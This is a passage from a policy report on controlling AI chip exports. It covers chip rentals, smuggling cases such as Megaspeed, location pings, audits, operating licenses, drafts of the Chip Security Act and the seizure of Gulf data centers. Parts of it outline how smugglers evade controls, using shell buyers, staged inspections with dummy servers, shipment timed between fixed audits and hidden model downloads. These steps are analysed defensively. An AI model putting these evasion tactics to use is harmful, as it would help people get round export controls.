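Congress has also considered the AI Overwatch Act, a bill on AI chips that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in January 2026. The bill covers in-country transfers, so it could also apply to some rentals if BIS is right that a change of remote user can count as such a transfer. Neither bill binds operators unless it becomes law, and both will lapse if that doesn't happen before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

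### Renting compared with exporting

There is a reasonable case for letting Chinese companies rent chips abroad instead of buying them. A company that buys H100s can use them for perhaps five years, and nobody outside China can switch them off unless the chips need an operating license to run. If a data center operator cuts off a renter after three months, the renter has had only 5% of that time. The renter also can't take the chips apart or resell them, and the operator has a record of how many the renter used.

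The weakness of this argument is that a customer keeps any model it has already trained. In three months, 400 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed do about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), that is enough to train a model with 14 billion parameters on nearly 15 trillion tokens. The customer could download the finished model, a file of about 28 gigabytes, in less than four minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the operator found out about the Hangzhou parent a day later and closed the account, the customer would still have the model.

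Even cutting off a customer in the middle of a training run may achieve little. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training so that a crash does not destroy their work. A customer that downloads a copy every night loses at most a day of training and can continue from that copy on other chips. The operator could forbid downloads and let the customer use the model only on the operator's servers, but many customers would refuse such terms, and a 28-gigabyte copy is easy to hide among ordinary traffic.

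A cutoff works much better against a customer running a finished model. The customer's service stops as soon as the operator suspends the account, and it can't restart until the customer finds other chips. But the customer may find them quickly, because opening a new account through another shell company is cheaper and faster than smuggling servers. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

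Renting out computing power is safer than exporting chips when the operator identifies the customer's owners before the work begins and is willing to turn the customer away. If the operator learns who the owners are only after three months, it can still cut off the customer, but the owners may already have the model they wanted.

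## Smuggled and resold chips: what each control catches

Unlike a company that rents chips, one that buys smuggled chips can run them for years with no operator able to cut off its access. Diversion usually starts with a lawful export to a buyer who looks legitimate, so most of the controls described so far have some chance of exposing it. They differ in how soon they do so and in whether anyone can still recover or disable the chips by then.

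### How many chips smugglers have moved

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is about 77 eight-chip servers a day, and enough chips in total for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The estimate is rough because nobody has a reliable record of where exported chips end up.

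In a statement to MIT Technology Review in early October 2026, relayed in Spanish by Infobae, Nvidia said that the authorities and the press had found only an insignificant amount of diversion compared with the computing power China already has. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had earlier claimed there was "no evidence" of diversion, according to the CAIS Action Fund.

The October statement covers what investigators have found, which may be much less than what smugglers have moved. The comparison with China's existing capacity also looks doubtful. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an interview from October 2026, one of the hosts put the stock of Chinese-designed chips in China at roughly one million H100 equivalents and the American stock at more than 30 million, and warned that everyone's numbers are uncertain. The 450,000 smuggled chips would equal about 45% of the Chinese-designed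 stock if each were as powerful as an H100, and over 20% if each were half as powerful. Smuggling looks small only when compared with the American stock, of which 450,000 H100s would be about 1.5%.

Two other routes to China may be as large, and no check for smuggled chips would close them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. TSMC builds chips to its customers' designs, so those chips would not have included a location check that Nvidia puts into its own products.

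Chips can also reach China legally. By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of H200s to China. If the sales had gone ahead, location checks would have correctly placed the chips in China but could not have shown whether a licensed buyer had passed some of them to the Chinese military.

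### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months over suspected smuggling, according to New York Times reporting summarized by Lau and colleagues. The case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's legal team contacted the agents. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. According to Infobae, Megaspeed says it complies with export control law and will cooperate with the American authorities.

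Different controls would catch different versions of the allegations. If Megaspeed shipped chips to China, a location check would have recorded missed replies from the day someone unplugged them. If it kept the chips in Southeast Asia and sold Chinese companies access over a network, the chips would have passed that check every day, and only questions about the customers could have exposed the arrangement.

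The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, about a year after the case went to the Justice Department. In the meantime, a supplier who checked the list would not have found Megaspeed on it. New shell companies also pass this check, because a company has to come under suspicion before it can be listed.

In a much larger case, a federal indictment of March 2026 alleges the diversion of about $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers. Assuming a price of $300,000 for an eight-chip server, that would be more than 8,000 servers, or about 67,000 chips. The Malaysian shell company described earlier bought 2,400 chips, and moving 450,000 would take nearly 190 schemes of that size.

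### From the false buyer to a server in China

The scheme with the 2,400 chips had four steps: a false buyer, a staged inspection, a shipment to China and, presumably, installation in a data center there. Only the seller can catch the smuggler at the first step, because the chips have not left the warehouse and cannot yet be checked by landmark timing or by an inspector's count at the buyer's site.

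A careful seller can ask who owns the buyer and what else it has bought, and can ask to see its electricity contract. If the 2,400 chips were H100s, they would fill 300 servers and draw about 3 megawatts, not counting cooling, and few shell companies have that much power available. Asking for the contract would not stop every smuggler, since this one did put the chips in a real data center. But renting a suitable building costs money, and investigators can later question the landlord and the power company.

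Staged inspections come in two forms, and the Malaysian case is an example of one. The chips were real and were where they should have been on the day of the inspection. The site would have passed even if an inspector had checked every chip's signature and a landmark server in Singapore had checked the chips' location. The smuggler deceived inspectors about what would happen to the chips afterward.

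The second form uses dummies, which are empty cases or cheaper servers with copied labels. An inspector who only reads labels may accept them. They would fail if the inspector asked each chip to sign a random number, because a dummy has no identity key. Dummies can also replace real chips after the real ones pass a first inspection, so later inspections need the same test.

The chips stop replying to the landmark while they are being shipped to China. If they are supposed to reply every day, the first missed reply comes within 24 hours, but the regulator may need a week or more to rule out a power cut or a repair. That may still be soon enough to question the owner while the crates are in a port. Without a location check, the regulator doesn't learn that the chips are missing until the next inspection. If inspections take place every six months and the chips leave the day after one, the smuggler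 has almost six months before the regulator finds out.

Once the chips are running in China, only one of the controls described so far would still affect them, which is an operating license that the issuer has stopped renewing. It would work if the new owner can't bypass it.

| What the smuggler does | What would first expose it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Orders through a shell company | The seller's questions about owners, site and power | Before shipment |
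| Shows dummy servers to an inspector | A signed reply demanded from each chip | During the visit |
| Shows real chips, then ships them | Missed replies to a location check | Days |
| The same, where there is no location check | The next inspection | Up to several months |
| Runs the chips in China | Nothing, but an expired operating license would stop them | Days to months |

The value of discovering smuggling falls quickly with time. Before shipment, the seller can cancel the order. A week after the chips go missing, customs officers may still intercept them. After six months, investigators can trace the middlemen and refuse the registered owner any further chips, which helps protect future shipments but does little about the missing chips.

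### When the owner sells its chips lawfully

A sale is not suspicious in itself. The Johor company might sell 80 of its H100s to a company in Bangkok because it wants newer hardware. Moving the chips from Malaysia to Thailand would be a re-export, while a sale to a buyer in Kuala Lumpur would be an in-country transfer. The chip security proposals before Congress would require the chips to have a working check in either case.

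The location check has to follow the change of owner, or it will treat an honest sale as theft. Bangkok is about 1,430 km from Singapore, so a reply takes at least 14 milliseconds by fiber. The chips would fail the 10-millisecond limit set for Johor on their first day in Thailand. A lawful sale might therefore go as follows:

1. The seller applies for permission to re-export the chips and gives the serial numbers and the buyer's name and address.
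2. The regulator approves the sale and enters a date on which the chips will go offline.
3. The buyer installs the chips, connects them and registers as their owner.
4. A landmark near Bangkok confirms that all 80 reply within the new limit.
5. The regulator releases the seller from responsibility for them.

The fourth step matters most because it keeps the seller responsible until the chips reply from their new location, which gives the seller a reason to check that the buyer exists. If the regulator released sellers as soon as they filed the papers, a smuggler could account for missing chips by inventing a buyer.

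When a chip changes hands, a check built into its firmware stays with it. A software agent like the one in Fleet Intelligence usually doesn't, so the buyer has to install it again. Site audits don't transfer either, so the new building needs its own inspector and possibly its own agreement with the host state.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), a discussion draft by a Michigan congressman, would have required export license holders to tell BIS promptly if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or showed signs of tampering. This requirement could miss problems with resold chips because the license holder is often the first seller, who may hear nothing about a chip after its second sale.

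A later version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), covers more of the supply chain. It would allow, but not require, the Commerce Secretary to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. The Secretary could demand information for that record from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chip. With such a record, BIS could ask the Bangkok buyer directly instead of relying on what Nvidia or the Johor company remembers.

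The 2026 amendment also accepts a company's own statement that all its chips are accounted for, but only if the company is headquartered in the United States, belongs to one that is, or has the Secretary's approval as reliable. An American company or subsidiary must also certify that it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Selling the chips ends that control, so an American cloud company that sold used chips to the Bangkok buyer could no longer vouch for them. The buyer would need audits, location checks or its own approval from the Secretary.

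Neither text specifies who must maintain the keys and firmware on old chips. This is a potentially serious gap, because the check on a chip could stop working while the chip is still worth smuggling. An H100 sold in 2023 may still be useful to a third owner in 2029. If someone has found a way to copy its identity key by then, only Nvidia can sign a firmware update to fix the flaw, and it may be supporting only newer products. The maker also has to keep the list of public keys available so that landmarks can check an old chip's signature. A rule could require makers to provide both services for as long as the chip remains under export control.

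### Covering the chips that already exist

A function that makers build only into new chips covers very little of the world's stock at first. The share rises as new chips are added. If total computing power grows by a factor *g* each year and owners retire nothing, the share with the new function after *t* years is:

share = 1 − 1/*g*ᵗ

The answer depends on how fast the stock grows. Petrie and Aarne estimated that older chips would stop mattering for the most advanced AI after 2.7 to 3.9 years. If chips stop mattering when they fall to 10% of total computing power, this range implies that the stock grows by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 each year. The table adds a slower rate of 1.5 for comparison.

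| Years after every new chip has the function | Growth of 1.5 times a year | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 44% | 57% |
| 2 | 56% | 69% | 81% |
| 3 | 70% | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 80% | 90% | 96% |

These are shares of computing power. The share of individual chips rises more slowly because each new chip does more work than an old one. Neither share starts to rise until makers begin shipping the function, which could take one to four years for new hardware.

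The figures also overstate the effect on smuggling, because they cover all chips worldwide and smugglers can choose which ones to buy. If new chips have a license lock and old ones don't, used H100s become more attractive to buyers in China, and their black-market price will probably rise. The 450,000 or so chips that smugglers may already have delivered will never get the lock.

A firmware update could shorten the wait for some functions. If Nvidia released one and the owners of half the existing computing power installed it, coverage would start at 50%. With total computing power growing by a factor of 1.8 a year, coverage would reach 72% after one year and 85% after two. Without the update, it would be 44% after one year.

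An update could give old chips the location check and probably the firmware version of Petrie's operating license. It could not add thousands of security blocks or a sealed enclosure, and it could do little to protect an identity key against someone who opens the chip. So the functions that could be added to old chips quickly are mostly ones that work against ordinary smugglers, while those that might withstand a well-funded laboratory require new hardware.

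Installation is uneven too. Large cloud companies that want more chips from Nvidia will update soon after they are told to, but an owner who intends to sell its chips to Shenzhen will delay for as long as it can. The half of the stock without the update would therefore contain most of the chips that worry the regulator. Requiring the update before any resale would help, because buyers who want documents showing a legal sale would refuse chips without it.

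### Four versions of the Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS, it would have required advanced AI chips to carry "chip security mechanisms" before export and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The mechanisms might include regular check-ins with a server to verify the chip's location. The deadline for the basic requirement would have been 180 days after enactment.

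The text has since become more flexible. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) compares the original with the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Rehman disclaims legal expertise but quotes the passages at issue. Huizenga's two amendments, from August 2025 and June 2026, show how the text changed before and after that version.

| Version | What the mechanism has to establish | Deadline | Reports to BIS |
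|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bill | Where the chip is | 180 days | Exporters must report credible evidence of diversion |
| August 2025 draft | Where the chip is | One year | License holders must report a wrong place, a wrong user or tampering |
| March 2026 committee text | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a country of concern | One year | The rule must require reports when a mechanism cannot rule this out |
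| June 2026 amendment | The same, as far as Commerce's own recommendations allow | One year | The rule may require such reports |

The change in the second column could let smugglers route chips through a country that is not a "destination of concern", meaning one under an American arms embargo or another that the Secretary names. If the Johor company secretly sent 80 chips to Jakarta, the August 2025 draft would have required a report once the license holder learned of it, because Jakarta is not the place on the license. Under the later versions, a mechanism that showed the chips to be in Indonesia would have been sufficient, unless the Secretary had listed Indonesia. The chips would have passed the check even if a smuggler planned to ship them on to China a month later.

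The March text's list of acceptable mechanisms was already in the August 2025 draft, which allowed audits at the approved site, certifications by American companies, and pings, the common name for delay-based location checks. Offering a choice is sensible because, as the CAIS Action Fund notes, audits suit data centers that stay off the Internet and so could not answer a ping. The Secretary may also require different mechanisms in different regions and from different companies. The Johor company is not American, so its practical options would be audits and pings unless the Secretary approved it as a reliable reporter.

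The June 2026 amendment would attach the measure to the annual defense bill. The Commerce Department would first study mechanisms that detect smuggling at a reasonable cost. It would have 210 days after enactment to make recommendations, 270 days to propose rules and a year to make them final. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the recommendations would be due in late July 2027, the proposed rules in late September and the final rules at the end of that year.

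Stronger mechanisms could take much longer. The Secretary would have two years to assess possible improvements and another two to require them, which puts the final deadline at the end of 2030. The August 2025 draft said the Secretary "shall" require any improvements the assessment identified, but the March and June 2026 texts say "may". Under the June text, the Secretary could also waive any of the requirements, but only after finding that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that existing export control powers have not dealt well enough with competing foreign chips that the rules don't cover. Congress would have to get 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis.

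The amendment seems to apply mainly to chips exported or transferred after the rule takes effect. The 1,000 H100s already in Johor might not need a mechanism until the company sold or moved them. However, the Secretary could verify the ownership and location of chips exported earlier.

### What the bill leaves out

Supporters of the bill often respond to critics by citing a clause about kill switches that appears in both of Huizenga's texts. Under this clause, nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing here means disabling a chip outside a permitted area.) Another clause says the same about location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

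Read literally, these clauses mean only that the law does not order the Secretary to require a kill switch; they do not forbid one. The 2026 text adds that the section does not limit the Secretary's other enforcement powers. The CAIS Action Fund describes the bill as "explicitly forbidding" backdoors, but neither of Huizenga's texts explicitly forbids kill switches. The difference may not matter in practice soon, since neither Nvidia nor the Commerce Department has shown any wish to introduce a kill switch.

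Under this bill, a regulator might learn that 80 chips had left Johor but could not stop them from working in Shenzhen. Representative Foster's planned licensing bill would address that.

Rehman's main complaint is that the bill accepts "periodic" on-site audits or inventories, so an audit on the first Monday of every January and July would qualify. Rehman wants random or very short-notice visits in addition to scheduled ones, as in nuclear inspections.

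Inspections are more likely to catch a company that moves its chips temporarily if the dates are random. Suppose a company wants to take its chips away for a 90-day training run and then bring them back. If inspectors come every six months on fixed dates, the company can start the day after a visit and return the chips before the next one. If they come on random days, still twice a year on average and at the same cost, there is about a 39% chance of at least one visit during those 90 days. Random dates matter less for a smuggler who never intends to return the chips, because an inspector will eventually find them missing. But there would still be about a 15% chance of a visit in the first month, when investigators have the best chance of finding the chips.

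The text doesn't prevent random audits, so the Commerce Department could add them in its rules without waiting for Congress. Rehman also objects that the record of chips and their users is optional. This seems the more serious problem, because auditors need a list that the company did not write.

### The defense bill in December 2026

The Chip Security Act gained support in November 2026, after the reports about Megaspeed and Huang's ties to one of its former executives. The Senate's version of the defense bill already contained several measures on China's access to AI chips, according to *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, supported adding chip restrictions to the final version. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the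 Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

That same day, Congress was still considering whether to require location trackers, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*. The head of an advocacy group told Marketplace there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass. His estimate covered the whole group of bills, so the chance for the tracker requirement may be lower.

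Critics also object to putting the act into the defense bill. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that this is inhibiting debate about the act. Congress nearly always passes the defense bill, and members who want to fund the military can't easily vote against it because of a few pages on chips. The drafting shows some signs of haste. The August 2025 discussion draft still contained a bracketed question about what record the Secretary was supposed to keep.

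### Whether chipmakers can do it

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Transformer, an earlier letter from the association and other industry groups had asked for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation.

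Representative Foster, however, says that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, they told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it. Foster cosponsors the bill, so he has an interest in the story, but other evidence supports the claim that Nvidia can do this. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) points out that developers have run delay-based checks on H100s. Nvidia itself now requires some foreign customers to use a tool that it says can verify where their chips are.

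The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. An engineer who says that a chip can answer a ping is talking about one chip with a cooperative owner. An association that calls a mandate "untested" may be thinking of millions of chips in dozens of countries, some behind firewalls that local law or company policy keeps closed. Nobody has tested the system at that scale. But it is hard to call the current bill "infeasible", because it allows audits, which inspectors already know how to do, and requires only techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law. The June amendment also provides for much of the review the industry asked for.

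Nvidia's public position has also moved. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the company's November 30 announcement as a notable shift for a company that has long resisted tighter controls. Nvidia said it trusted Congress, working with the administration, to decide which chips can go to countries of concern and in what quantities. It also promised a chief compliance officer who will report to the chief executive and the board, but it did not endorse the Chip Security Act. Nvidia can accept limits on sales to China, where its data center revenue is already near zero, more easily than a duty to track chips everywhere else.

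### What pings and inspections cost

CSET compared the options in *Tracking AI Chips*, a report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. In September 2026 it concluded that pings were the cheapest, according to MIT Technology Review's account as relayed by Infobae. The same account describes pings as the hardest to evade.

A rough calculation suggests that pings would be cheaper than inspections, but not by a wide margin, at the scale of a million chips spread over 1,000 sites the size of the one in Johor. Inspecting each site twice a year would take 2,000 visits. At an assumed $10,000 a visit, including travel and the report, that would cost $20 million a year. The higher of the two earlier estimates for a landmark network was $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

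The cost gap between visits and landmarks grows with the number of chips. Visits for ten million chips at sites of the same size would cost about $200 million, while the landmarks would cost little more than before, because one server can time many chips. Larger sites would narrow the gap, since sampling 10,000 chips in one building costs an inspector less than sampling them in ten. Neither figure includes the operators' own costs.

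Comparing cost per chip is also incomplete because the two methods produce different evidence. Daily pings can show that a connected chip is close enough to its landmark, while twice-yearly inspections can show that a disconnected chip is in its rack and may reveal a hall full of dummies. For the 1,000 chips in Johor, daily pings and one or two random visits a year would probably cost the regulator less than $25,000 a year. That is less than 0.1% of the chips' value if they are worth about $37 million, at the server price assumed earlier.

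## When a government seizes a data center

A government can seize a whole data center, along with its power supply, its cooling and perhaps its staff, while a smuggler has to get the chips out unnoticed. Seizing the 1,000 H100s in Johor would hardly be worth the diplomatic trouble, but companies are building much larger sites abroad. In 2025, Nellis reported for Reuters that the first phase of Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 is building in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Nvidia and other partners, would probably hold 100,000 Nvidia chips.

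An owner can lose a data center in four ways. The host state can nationalize it under its own laws, or an invading army can capture it. Insiders can steal chips or data while the owner still runs the site. An attack can destroy the machines, which leaves nobody with the computing power.

| Control | Host state nationalizes the site | Invader captures it | Insiders steal from it | Attack destroys it |
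|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Continue only if the state agrees | End | Continue | Can only count wreckage |
| Export license conditions | Bind the old operator, not the state | Bind nobody on the site | Still bind the operator | Have nothing left to cover |
| Customer checks and cutoffs | The state chooses the users | The invader chooses the users | Continue | End |
| Meters and logs | The state controls them | The invader controls them | Continue, but insiders may alter them | End |
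| Location check | Finds the chips in place until the state blocks it | Probably gets no replies | Gets no replies from stolen chips | Gets no replies |
| Operating license | Runs out if the issuer stops renewing it | Runs out, unless the invader breaks the lock | Runs out after the owner reports the theft | Makes no difference |

### Nationalization

A host state can seize a data center by passing a decree, appointing a new manager and continuing to pay the same staff. Soon after the American agreements of May 2025, Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* said that Gulf states could "try to seize control of the chips" if they decided that AI had become too important to leave in other hands. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, thought that nationalizing several data centers and combining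 their chips would not be straightforward. They recommended dividing the chips among competing companies. Neither article estimates how likely a seizure is.

Dividing the chips among several companies protects less against seizure if all the companies are on one campus. Under a reported plan, the United Arab Emirates could buy 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating on the same five-gigawatt site. A government that took over the campus would not have to move the chips far to combine them.

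So far, there is much less to seize. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department authorized 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for G42 and the Saudi company Humain in November 2025, and that only a first batch had reached G42 by mid-July 2026.

The host state might also leave the operator in charge and give it secret orders. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. If a ministry secretly demanded the use of half the chips, the inventory would still be correct and the chips would still respond to the landmark. An issuer of operating licenses would probably keep renewing them because it would have no evidence of a change.

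After an open seizure, the owner may have a legal claim. At least 2,608 international investment agreements are in force, and many require compensation for expropriation, according to Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout*, a note in which the law firm advertises its services. But a treaty has to cover that particular investor, and the usual remedy is money, so the state would keep the chips.

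### Capture, theft and destruction

An invader is harder to influence than a host state. It may already be under an American embargo and so have no future chip deliveries to lose. It can also send the chips back to its own country. Brookings notes that H100s are portable enough to smuggle, while some other AI processors, such as the Cerebras WSE-3, are much harder to steal.

The staff could try to wreck the machines before they leave, but 100,000 chips fill 12,500 eight-chip servers. Even if 20 people each smashed a server every two minutes, they would need about 21 hours. Switching off the power would be much faster. Under the later version of Petrie's operating license, losing power would also clear every chip's remaining allowance, so the invader would need new licenses to restart the chips.

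Insider theft leaves the most controls in place. The owner still has the building, the records and the help of the local police, and can ask the license issuer to stop renewing licenses for the stolen chips' serial numbers. The main danger is an employee who knows when the inspectors come and can edit the inventory. An outside copy of the shipping records would limit what that employee could hide.

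Destruction is the only one of the four that has clearly happened to major data centers in the Gulf. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE, and another drone landed nearby and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from fire suppression (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). The strikes took two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region offline. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, called them the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of Amazon's size, according to Tom's Hardware (*Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*).

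Amazon said two days later that recovery in the UAE was progressing, but Just Security reported in July that its servers in both countries had been offline since early March. By then a ceasefire had collapsed and Iranian missiles had hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again. Iran's Revolutionary Guard had also threatened the Stargate UAE campus in a video.

Amazon's guards, fences and cameras are meant to keep out intruders. Neither they nor any function inside a chip can stop a missile. A strike could also help a smuggler, because burned chips and sold chips both stop responding to location checks. Inspectors would have to search the wreckage for serial numbers, which a fire may have made unreadable.

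Operating licenses could make recovery slower. Suppose a strike cut the power but left most of the chips intact. If the chips were designed to clear their allowance when they lost power, their lawful owner would need new licenses to run them again. If the network were also down, someone might have to carry the licenses in by hand during a war.

### What a seizer gets before the licenses run out

Suppose a government seizes 100,000 H100s with 30-day operating licenses, and the issuer refuses to renew any of them. If every license was new on the day of the seizure, the government can use the chips for:

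100,000 chips × 30 days × 24 hours = 72 million chip-hours

That is the most the government can get without breaking the lock or finding unused licenses on the site. If it seized the data center at a random point in the license period, it would get about half as much on average.

The table compares this with other license lengths. It assumes that the chips run at 40% of their peak speed, that an hour on one chip is worth $2, and that chips without a license lock have four useful years left.

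| License | Chip-hours after the seizure, at most | Operations | Value at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 2.4 million | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | $4.8 million |
| 30 days | 72 million | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | $144 million |
| One year | 876 million | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | $1.8 billion |
| No license needed | 3.5 billion | 5.0 × 10²⁷ | $7.0 billion |

Thirty days is long enough to do damage. European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The government in this example could run ten times that many before the chips stopped. With one-day licenses, it could run only about a third of the EU threshold.

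In practice, a new owner would probably need some of the 30 days to get such a large cluster working. The calculation also assumes that the issuer learns of the seizure immediately. If the state hid the seizure for three renewals, it would gain another 216 million chip-hours.

### Whether the loss would deter a seizure

A government considering a seizure has to allow for the chance that its engineers can break the lock. Let *p* be the chance that the lock holds for the four years, and *L* the chip-hours available before the licenses expire. For simplicity, assume that if the lock fails, it fails immediately. The government can then expect:

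(1 − *p*) × 3,504 million + *p* × *L*

If the lock has a 90% chance of holding, the government gets an expected 415 million chip-hours under 30-day licenses, about 12% of what it would get from unlocked chips. One-day licenses reduce this only to 353 million. With 30-day licenses, raising the chance that the lock holds to 95% would reduce it to 244 million. Once licenses are as short as a month, spending money on a stronger lock is therefore likely to reduce the government's expected chip-hours more than shortening the licenses further.

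At $2 each, the 415 million chip-hours are worth about $830 million, before subtracting electricity and wages. The chips would have cost about $3.75 billion at the server price assumed earlier. A government that expected to pay full compensation would lose money by seizing locked chips but might profit from seizing unlocked ones, whose use is worth about $7 billion. This reasoning applies only to a government that cares about the price and believes the lock works, so the lock would not deter an army invading for territory.

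Seizing a data center would have drawbacks even if its chips needed no operating license. Nvidia would stop sending spare chips and signed firmware, so faults and security flaws would go unrepaired and the damage would build gradually. If 10% of the working chips failed each year and the government could replace none of them, about 66,000 of the 100,000 chips would still work after four years.

Losing staff could matter sooner, particularly in the UAE, where many specialists come from abroad and could leave. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the country's AI talent was educated there, compared with over 50% in Saudi Arabia and nearly 70% in the United States.

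For a country that wants to stay in the AI industry, the biggest loss from seizing a data center is probably access to the next generation of chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy call the threat to withhold future export licenses Washington's strongest tool, because AI chips last only three to five years. If the world's computing power grows by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 a year, the range used earlier, a fixed stock of seized chips would fall to between a tenth and a twenty-eighth of its original share after four years. The threat deters a government planning years ahead, but not one that wants to finish a single project this month.

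### The models stored beside the chips

A data center may also hold model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run. Anyone who copies them can use the model on other chips. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and would take about 27 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second. A government that controls the building can also remove the drives.

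Disabling the 100,000 chips would not get the weights back. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so four servers with eight H100s each have enough memory to load that model. A government that already owned four such servers could start using the model the same day, although it could serve far fewer people than the original site.

The model's owner can store the weights encrypted and keep the decryption key in another country. If soldiers seized the machines while they were switched off, they would get files they couldn't read. But a model normally has to be decrypted in the chips' memory while it runs, and a skilled attacker who controls the machines may be able to copy it from there. So the owner would need enough warning to shut the model down before losing control of the network.

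Petrie and colleagues suggest that the sealed FlexHEG processors could go further by letting a model run only on particular chips and guaranteeing that nobody can extract it. If the enclosure, which is still unproven, kept the state out, this would be the most useful protection in a nationalization, where the machines may never switch off.

Researchers raised this problem before the Gulf agreements. In 2024, Yusuf Mahmood of RAND told Transformer that weights would be "significantly harder" to secure abroad, and Konstantin Pilz said American intelligence agencies would be less able to investigate thefts there. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* describes a visit to a G42 data center whose security, according to G42 and Microsoft, matched typical American commercial standards. The visitors found no reason to doubt this but left open whether such security would stop state-backed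 thieves. It would offer even less protection against the host state, which can order the guards to let its agents in.

For now, the most reliable protection is to keep the most valuable weights out of data centers that a hostile government might seize. A company could still use those sites for models it has already released publicly. This approach gives the company somewhat less flexibility, but it works with existing chips.

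### The buyer state's objection

Operating licenses pose a risk even to a government that has no plans to seize a data center. If the United States controlled the renewals, it could let the licenses lapse during a dispute over trade or military bases, and the chips would stop working just as they would after a seizure. A country that had paid billions of dollars for 100,000 chips with 30-day licenses would have at most a month to give in or find replacements.

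The March strikes caused outages that affected banking and payments, according to Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. The outages give some idea of what a sudden loss of computing can do to a host country, although a lock on AI chips would not stop the ordinary processors that handle most payments. But if banks, hospitals and ministries came to depend on AI systems, a foreign government could interrupt their work by locking the chips.

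Supporters of licenses could answer that these countries already depend on the United States for chips. In an essay on AI coercion, Just Security similarly argues that "the mere fact of dependence creates leverage", and cites China's control of about 90% of rare earth refining as another example. But an ordinary export ban stops only future deliveries, so the host can keep using its existing chips for years. An operating license would let the supplier's government disable those chips too, even though the host has paid for them. Ansari considers this concentration of power the main objection to remote disablement, ahead of the technical difficulties.

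Buyers have reacted to this kind of dependence before. CSIS reports that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have abandoned or reconsidered purchases of the American F-35 fighter, partly because they worried that the United States could control it through its software. Cost was another reason, so it is unclear how much the software mattered. CSIS also cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device whose keys the US government could obtain. European and Asian firms responded by selling alternatives that they advertised as more private.

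The same could happen with AI chips. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) warns that traditional American partners increasingly worry about relying on American technology, and that this may increase demand for computing power from elsewhere. If buyers switched to chips without a lock, the United States would lose both the sales and the means of control. Few buyers could switch soon, since other suppliers cannot yet match the quantity and quality of Nvidia's chips.

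### China's dispute over the H20

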